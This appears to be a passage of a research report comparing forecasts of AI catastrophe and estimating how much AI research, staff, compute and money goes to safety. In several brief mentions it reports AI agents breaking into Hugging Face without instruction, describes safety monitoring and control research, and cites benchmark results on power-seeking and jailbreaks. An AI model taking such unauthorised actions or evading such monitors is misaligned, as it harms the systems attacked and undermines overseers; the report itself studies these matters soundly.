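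### How other forecasts compare

Samotsvety's question is the closest match to the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. If the risk were spread evenly, Samotsvety's estimate of 10% over ten years would be about 5% over five, a quarter of the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone. However, the Samotsvety estimate comes from only six people.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. They estimated the chance that AI would cause more than 10% of humanity to die within a five-year period. That is about 800 million deaths, or 800 times the Delphi threshold. The median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.35%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%, according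 to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked another panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public two questions. One used the tournament's threshold. The other was about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031.

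The table arranges the estimates approximately from the lowest threshold to the highest.

| Threshold | Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute, experts in 2026 | By 2031 | About 16% |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | Saeri and colleagues, top five risks | By 2030 | 12.8–21.5% for each risk |
| 1 million deaths in one year | Samotsvety | Over ten years | About 10% |
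| More than 10% of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute, experts in 2026 | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| More than 10% of humanity | Hadshar, AI experts in 2022 | By 2030 | 0.35% |
| More than 10% of humanity | Hadshar, superforecasters in 2022 | By 2030 | 0.01% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Hadshar, AI experts in 2022 | By 2030 | 0.02% |

### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

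The 2026 panel is the best evidence of how the threshold affects estimates, because the same experts answered both questions. They put the probability of the smaller event at about 16% and the probability of a tenth of humanity dying at between 0.08% and 1%, so the lower threshold made the estimate roughly 15 to 200 times higher.

The Delphi study's highest figure, 21.5%, is about 60 times the 0.35% from the tournament's AI experts. That is within the range, so definitions could explain the whole difference between these two groups. They are unlikely to fully explain the difference from the superforecasters. The Delphi figure is more than 2,000 times their 0.01%, so even a 200-fold adjustment would leave a gap of about 11 times. The superforecasters in 2022 therefore probably did think AI was much less dangerous in the near term than the Delphi experts did three years later. The superforecasters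 on the 2026 panel gave the smaller event a 70% chance by 2050, slightly more than the experts did, so they were not generally less worried.

This calculation is rough. The Delphi figure is for one of 24 risks, while the 2026 question covers every kind of AI-driven event and has a threshold of only 50 deaths, so the Delphi experts look considerably more pessimistic. But their scale also counts gradual losses and damage to democracy or privacy, which the 2026 question mostly leaves out because it asks about a single event.

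Forecasts about biological weapons provide a partial check on the Delphi estimate of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over five years, 1.5% a year comes to about 7%, a third of the Delphi estimate, even though the epidemic would need only a tenth of the deaths in the Delphi threshold. Much of the 21% therefore probably reflects cyberattacks, other weapons or the low financial threshold, unless the Delphi experts were more worried about pandemics.

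Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. In the tournament, sceptics argued that people would defend themselves and that killing so many would be extremely difficult logistically. Others replied that an AI could try many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

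### Whose estimates deserve more trust?

The superforecasters' record on AI is poor so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their predictions with what happened. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

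Both groups underestimated AI, which is a reason to think their estimates of catastrophe by 2030 were too low. The 2026 panel's experts considered such a catastrophe about 12 times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. In their slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, which is hard to reconcile with the agents that broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The higher estimates may still be wrong. Participants who did better on the tournament's short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks, and the Delphi experts have no comparable record.

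Extra money may do more good if spent on a less likely catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and of one from AI at 2.13%. But when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks, they gave AI the largest share, perhaps because they thought work on AI was short of money. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily each of the 24 risks could be reduced, so their ranking can't show where extra effort would do the most good.

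## How much AI research is about safety?

Extra work on a risk tends to do more good when few people are already working on it. Several groups have estimated safety's share of AI research by counting published papers, which are the easiest kind of work to count. Their estimates range from about 2% to 12%, mostly because the groups counted different papers and defined safety differently. At the main conferences, the share has risen steeply since 2020.

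### AI articles of every kind

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has made the broadest estimate. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI articles, and the yearly number grew by 315% over that period. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 articles, again about 2% of the total, with the yearly number growing by 312%.

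ETO's latest tables cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. It also lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, or 25% of the world total, so there are about 1.84 million AI articles overall. Safety's share is therefore roughly 3%. This is weak evidence of a rise from 2%, because the percentages are rounded and ETO has since changed its database.

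Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in both the United States and China. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of AI safety articles with an American author grew by 66%, while the number of all AI articles with an American author grew by 35%. For China, the figures were 365% and 119%. Safety made up 4.5% of the American articles and 1.5% of the Chinese ones. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so it may miss some Chinese safety research.

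For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI, about 10% of the total. Weighting articles by citations to reflect their influence would raise a 2% share for safety to about 3.5%, because the average safety article in the 2018–2023 data had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16.

ETO defines safety research broadly, as research that focuses on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That includes robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs), explaining AI decisions and reducing bias. A paper on a self-driving car that misreads signs in fog would count, but one on how AI might destabilise governments would not, because the harm is too indirect. The definition also excludes most public-policy research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little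 research* notes that some people in the field object to stretching "safety" beyond existential risk, while others welcome it.

To apply the definition to so many articles, ETO's staff first labelled a sample by hand. They wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. They then used the rules to label more articles and trained a classifier on the results. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes flags articles wrongly, and even small error rates matter when the true share is small. Suppose 200 of 10,000 articles are about safety. A classifier that found all 200 but also flagged 1% of the others would report 298, so the share would appear to be about 3% instead of 2%.

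### Three leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* presents a narrower count, a tracker that covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three of the most important machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into safety, truthfulness, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. "Safety" here means mainly work on the most capable models and on misalignment.

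The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year, but this probably makes little difference because the three conferences have had similar shares.

The tracker's makers describe the rise since 2019 as roughly 25-fold, but that figure depends heavily on the 2019 count of just nine papers. If the model missed three safety papers that year, the true rise would be 19-fold. The doubling since 2024 is much more reliable because it is based on hundreds of papers. But between 2023 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers rose by 643, while the number of other AI papers rose by nearly 5,000.

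Most of the new safety papers come from outside the specialist safety organisations. The tracker's makers searched affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of such organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. They estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the fall. Safety has evidently become a normal subject for machine-learning researchers, although some of them may have started calling their existing work "safety".

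### Why the counts differ

Other studies have used different collections of papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that the share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% in a collection of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

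| Count | Papers and years | What counts as safety | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first count | AI articles of every kind, 2017–2022 | Broad, including robustness, explanation and bias | Classifier trained with hand-labelled examples and rules | 2% |
| ETO, latest data | The same, 2019–2024 | The same | The same | About 3% (calculated from country figures) |
| Conference tracker | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Mainly misalignment and the most capable models | Language model reads title and abstract | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in partial 2026 |
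| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems | Language model reads title and abstract | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Very broad, including bias, privacy and policy | Keywords, then a language model | 12% |

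ETO uses a broader definition than the tracker but finds a lower share because its total includes a vast amount of applied work, such as a hospital team's paper on reading X-rays, that would rarely appear at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three conferences the tracker covers. Strauss and colleagues get the highest share partly because they look only at generative AI and at institutions prominent in the field. The tracker and Silva and Oduro nearly agree for 2025, but this is only limited confirmation because they cover the same three conferences. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) also reports growth in safety research, across more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences.

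The share also depends on how papers are sorted. Strauss and colleagues first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "risk", "control" or "evaluation". That left about half of the papers, and a language model then rejected roughly two-thirds of those. Keywords alone would have given a share several times higher. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) filtered papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then with a language model. It found 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms, 2,959 that matched only ethics terms and 609 that matched both. Counting the papers that matched both as safety papers would increase the safety total by 21%.

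The tracker's own figures show how much depends on where the boundary lies. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. Its results can help people detect a dangerous goal, but they can also help engineers build a better model. Research on adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them, can be about criminals getting past safeguards or about ordinary reliability. Here is what happens to the share for all years together if someone moves these subjects out of safety:

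| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of 55,794 |
|---|---|---|
| All the tracker's safety subjects | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without adversarial robustness | 2,030 | 3.6% |
| Without interpretability | 1,671 | 3.0% |
| Without either | 1,373 | 2.5% |

A narrow definition of safety, covering only the most direct work on dangerous models, might include just six small subjects: tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, scheming and deception, control, deliberately misaligned test models, and biological risk. Together they have 159 papers, or 0.3%. A broader definition would raise the share, because the tracker excludes truthfulness and much reliability research from safety.

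### What the safety papers study

Interpretability is the largest subject in the tracker, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, has 457, adversarial robustness has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. These four subjects make up nearly three-quarters of the safety papers.

Some subjects have very few papers. The tracker lists 45 on safety among multiple AI systems and nine on control, which means limiting what an AI can do even if it is misaligned. Both subjects are directly relevant to the attack on Hugging Face. Only three papers cover biological risk, although experts rate weapons among the most serious dangers.

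*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on improving the use of human feedback in training and 24% on interpretability. None was mainly about safety among multiple AI systems or about controlling untrusted AI.

These gaps may be smaller than they look. Safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which the tracker doesn't cover. Its makers therefore describe it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the whole field. A new subject such as control may also take a few years to reach the big conferences. In work on biological risk, a researcher who finds a way to misuse a model may have good reason not to publish it.

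### What companies and universities leave out

Strauss and colleagues asked whether published research deals with the problems that AI causes once it is in use. They compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities, including Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of the 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 795 were academic and 383 corporate. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. On that basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research and 12% of the universities'.

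Safety research therefore made up a slightly larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while most of the research on ethics and bias came from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for eight areas in which deployed systems could do harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones touched on any of them. For misinformation, the adjusted counts were 8 corporate papers and 53 academic ones. They found no papers on users becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, and only four on moderating and filtering content.

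The search looked for particular words in titles and abstracts, so it could miss relevant papers that used different ones. It also included papers that had nothing to do with safety; only 26% of the medical papers qualified as safety and reliability research. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but search terms alone don't easily explain such low counts across so many areas.

Strauss and colleagues blame access to data and commercial incentives. Companies can see how millions of people use their products, but publishing evidence of harm could bring lawsuits or put off customers. Outside researchers would be freer to publish but can't see the records. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to privacy-protected records, with legal protection for companies and researchers who take part. Companies may also study these problems without publishing the results.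 In that case the research exists but isn't public, though this may make little difference to a regulator who has to judge whether a product is safe.

### When safety work is also capability work

Safety often isn't a separate kind of research, although every count so far treats it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known example, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, as Delaney and colleagues point out, but it also made chatbots far more useful. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of preprints on the technique rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. The tracker found 744 safety papers of all kinds in 2025. The two sources cover different papers, but papers on a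 single technique could clearly outnumber all other safety papers if they were counted as safety research.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each model a score, measure anything other than general capability. If the benchmarks don't, a company could get higher "safety" scores just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

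The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine each model's results into one capability score, using the weighting that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

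The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, runs from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for exactly opposite ones. For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, D is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

The table shows some of the results. In every row, a higher benchmark score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

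| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
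| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the first four safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least that strongly. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms but behaved worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that tests for harmful and power-seeking behaviour (a correlation of −49.9% with capability).

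A correlation across models doesn't prove that capability caused the safer answers. The companies that can afford the most computing power may also do the most safety training, in which case both scores would rise together. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. Among these models, the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7%. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may show different patterns.

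Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability. There are now many more benchmarks to check. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogues 195 released between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that the coherence of safety measurement has not kept pace with their number. Adding benchmarks does not solve the problem, because a new one can correlate with capability as closely as an old one.

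A developer might reply that some gains in capability make systems safer. A medical chatbot that invents fewer drug doses is safer for patients, whether the improvement comes from a safety team or a larger model. Supervising AI that is more capable than people will probably require very capable AI assistants, so a rule that excluded everything linked to capability could exclude some of the most important safety research.

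The reply is right about outcomes, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. But the same progress can increase other dangers, as the result for biological weapons shows. Better outcomes are also a poor reason to count ordinary capability work as safety effort. If larger models would have made up fewer doses anyway, a researcher who spent a year on that problem may have added little, and could have worked on one that doesn't improve as models grow.

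The most useful measure of safety effort would count only work that makes AI safer than ordinary development would. Most counts use only titles and abstracts, which don't contain enough information to judge this. Researchers also have reasons to use the word "safety" broadly, since it can attract grants and improve a company's image.

### What companies don't publish

Safety work matters most at the companies that build the most capable models, but published papers are least reliable as a guide to the work done there. OpenAlex, the large research catalogue that Strauss and colleagues used, contained nothing from Anthropic, so they collected that company's work from its website. They also saw signs that several institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep results from competitors, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind.

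The post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share from companies' online publications. A reader objected that leading developers rarely share research that would improve their best models, whereas many still publish safety work. That would inflate the estimate. For example, if a company publishes 9 of its 90 capability projects and 6 of its 10 safety projects, safety makes up 40% of its papers but only 10% of its projects.

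Companies hold back some safety research too. Delaney and colleagues write that publishing it may help competitors or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, or that nobody may have time to write the paper. Interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish, so it may look like a larger part of the companies' safety work than it is. Leaving out unpublished safety research makes safety's share of AI research look too small, but probably not by enough to offset the effect of leaving out unpublished capability research.

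Papers also differ enormously in cost, so the number of papers on a subject is only loosely related to the resources people put into it.

Paper counts are therefore good evidence that safety has gone from a rare subject to a regular one at the main AI conferences, and fairly good evidence of which topics researchers there seldom publish on. They don't measure what fraction of a leading developer's effort goes to safety, because a company with a high share of safety papers may be leaving much of its other work unpublished.

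## How much staff, money and computing power do developers give to safety?

Staff, computing power and money measure a developer's safety effort more directly than papers do, but companies disclose little about any of them. The best recent estimates are that safety staff make up about 3% of employees at four leading companies, and that one of the four, Anthropic, devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety during a week in July 2026. Both figures may well be too low, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

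### Early surveys of AGI projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active attempt to build AGI. The survey found 45, most of which were not active on safety, although companies did better than university groups. It was an early source of the complaint that safety is neglected, and McLean and colleagues cited it as evidence.

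*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) updated Baum's earlier list and found 72 active projects. Most were still not active on safety, and some openly dismissed the concern. The list grew mainly because the researchers searched more widely, including on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They concluded that at least 70 projects had already existed in 2017, 25 more than Baum had found.

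Both surveys used only public information. In 2020 the team called a project "active" if it had dedicated safety efforts, "moderate" if it only acknowledged the issue, "dismissive" if it rejected the concern and "unspecified" if public sources didn't show which label applied. The summary chart grouped projects that had published nothing on safety with those that dismissed it. A project with an unpublished safety plan would therefore look the same as one with no plan.

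The surveys also gave every project equal weight, although the largest had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. If one project with 500 staff works on safety and nine projects with 5 staff each do not, 90% of the projects neglect safety but employ only about 8% of the staff.

The developers have changed a great deal since then. In 2020 a project with about 50 full-time staff counted as large, and two of the four largest were academic brain-research projects. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not exist yet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all count as "active" today, because even a small dedicated effort qualifies. The surveys are good evidence that visible safety work was rare among people trying to build AGI before 2021, but they are little help in judging how much today's leading companies do.

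### Safety staff at four companies

In March 2026 Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. The estimate appeared in a Bloomberg column in Mint. The columnist turned to Glass.ai after the companies declined to provide their own numbers.

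Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people whose work involved aligning AI with human values, keeping it secure or protecting users' mental health. Its generous definition included temporary safety fellows and participants in bug bounties, which pay people, often outsiders, for reporting flaws. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", but they may not mention safety online, so the search probably missed some of them.

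OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, and again declined to give their own. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which replied that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. This is plausible, and a search for safety staff might miss such work. If 1,000 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would do as much work as 100 full-time specialists, but the search might find none of them. However, only the companies can show how common this is, and until they do there is little basis for a higher figure.

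The share also depends on the total of 11,000, which presumably includes many salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of the employees were researchers and engineers, and that half included all the safety staff, nearly 7% of technical staff would work on safety.

Headcount is also a poor measure of results. The columnist points out that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. A few good safety researchers could be similarly productive, but testing every new model before release takes more routine work than a dozen people could do.

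OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work, and it sped up after the attack on Hugging Face. Workweeks are a better measure of safety staffing than job titles because they can include part-time work.

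But a growth rate doesn't show safety's share. OpenAI also says that safety and alignment had the largest absolute increase of its major research areas, but that doesn't prove their share rose. If every area had grown by 77%, the largest area would have had the largest increase and all the shares would have stayed the same.

### Safety workers worldwide

A 2025 estimate put the number of full-time AI safety workers worldwide at about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate came from adding up staff at more than 100 organisations, including charities, university groups, government bodies and small companies.

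The worldwide estimate included only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. About six months later, Glass.ai counted three times as many at Anthropic. Hiring may explain part of the difference, but Glass.ai's broader definition of safety staff probably explains more. For example, Glass.ai would count someone who protects a chatbot from hackers, but the worldwide estimate might not.

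The worldwide estimate omits many people who work on safety at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations, and it seems to leave out several Chinese groups. One researcher said that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, had about 18 people, not the 10 listed. The estimate also overcounts in places. It included 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the most advanced AI.

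The total is therefore best read as roughly the size of the organisations that specialise in safety. It is too uncertain to use for a precise ratio of safety researchers to other AI researchers, but it has grown so much since 2022 that counting errors are unlikely to explain all of the increase.

### A week of computing at Anthropic

AI companies use their chips to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. How they divide this computing power reveals something about their priorities, and outsiders may eventually be able to check the division. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify.

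Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced three measures of AI development: how much research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety.

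Anthropic's definition of safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called its estimate conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability. If, for example, another 10% of the compute had served both purposes equally, counting half of it as safety would have raised safety's share from 6% to 11%.

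A single week is a small sample. Training a large model can occupy many chips for weeks, so safety's share could fall sharply during a training run and recover afterwards, even if the safety teams' work didn't change. Anthropic plans to publish the figure regularly, which would show how much it varies, and to let outside evaluators monitor it.

The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the compute that runs Claude for customers. If customers used half of Anthropic's compute, safety research would have taken about 3% of the total.

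As Anthropic warned, a low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a low share of effort, because safety research often needs relatively little computing. The compute figure is more useful for tracking one company over time than for judging whether its safety teams have enough people.

Safety's share was about twice as high, at 12%, in the part of Anthropic's research that AI agents drove. This may be because agents can run many small safety experiments but do not direct the largest training runs. If so, the higher figure reflects the kind of work agents do more than a difference in priorities.

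Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a comparable share. In August 2026, OpenAI said that the monitoring it introduced after the attack on Hugging Face adds about 20% to the compute required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 20% applies only to the computing being monitored, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains, although its headline refers to companies devoting 20% of their resources to alignment. Detectors that use little compute check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for closer inspection.

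If OpenAI monitored half of its computing, monitoring would add 10 units for every 100 it would otherwise use, or about 9% of the new total of 110. If it monitored everything, the share would be 20 out of 120, or about 17%. That 17% would be computing used for one safeguard, so comparing it with Anthropic's 6% wouldn't show that OpenAI does three times as much safety research.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

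In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

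Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. But Leike also said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1–2%. That figure is second-hand, but it fits the other accounts.

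OpenAI later said it was upholding the commitment, which could be true if the pledge covered safety work throughout the company. However, OpenAI announced the compute and the new team together, so people naturally assumed the compute was for the team.

The wording also left unclear how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and one of Kahn's sources said that the team never found out. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, the team could have little computing power for years before anyone could say that the company had broken its promise.

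OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so even keeping the promise in full might give safety only a small share of the company's later compute. If a company had 100 units of compute at the time of the pledge and 1,000 units four years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the new total. A pledge is much easier to check if it specifies a share of current compute, a period and the work that qualifies.

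### Money

Companies' spending on safety is even harder to establish. Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, contains nearly 80 pages on risks and warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But the version that Reuters saw in September 2026 did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing*. It also warned that the returns on this spending are unclear.

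Anthropic's prospectus does show its overall spending. Operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure (Reuters, *Anthropic's IPO filings*). Compute and infrastructure cost another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

Safety computing probably cost much less than 6% of the $8.95 billion, or about $540 million, over the six months, because a large part of that total paid for running Claude for customers. The 6% also comes from one week in July, just after the six months ended. The $540 million leaves out salaries, which may be the larger cost for safety teams that use little compute.

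If each of the 1,100 specialist safety workers counted in 2025 cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, the field would cost $330 million, or 2.6% of Anthropic's operating expenses that year. The cost per person is an assumption, but doubling it would raise the percentage to only about 5%. Anthropic's expenses cover much more than research, so this is a comparison of scale and not an estimate of safety's share. It does suggest that Anthropic alone spent many times as much as all the specialist safety organisations combined.

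### What companies publish about their own work

Without internal figures, some people have used the research on companies' websites to estimate how much of it is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge from titles whether 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind were about safety. Safety's share seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, the company best known for safety.

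Readers soon pointed out that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. The share of safety work on the company's main research page could therefore fall even if its researchers were publishing more safety work than before. The count's author accepted the criticism and planned a new version.

The count for Google DeepMind also includes a lot of scientific research, such as its work on proteins, which the company can publish without helping rivals build better chatbots. This makes safety look like a smaller part of its work than it would if the count covered only general-purpose AI.

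OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so one more safety post could noticeably change safety's share for that year. Each post also counts the same, regardless of the effort behind it. At best, the trends are a reason to ask the companies for better data.

### Effort that is hard to count

Product teams do a good deal of safety work. For example, engineers building a chatbot might train it to respond well to a suicidal user, or add a check that stops it from deleting files without permission. A count based on job titles could miss this work. A record of how employees spend their time would include it, but someone would still have to decide whether it was extra safety effort or just part of making a product that works.

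These measures also leave out delays. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic disclosed in its public filing that it had delayed training a new model over security concerns. Delaying training for safety can be expensive if it lets competitors get ahead, but it adds nobody to the safety staff and may use no computing power.

Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth. A safety team of 20 with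 plenty of agents may now get more done than a team of 40 without them, so staff counts are hard to interpret without compute figures.

Compute figures depend on who classifies the work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for limiting how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. That is sensible for a legal limit, but when used to measure safety effort, it makes safety's share look smaller than it is, as does Anthropic's rule about work that serves both purposes. Reporting mixed work as a separate category would avoid this and let readers see how much of the share depends on where the company drew the line.

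## Are risk management and regulation keeping up?

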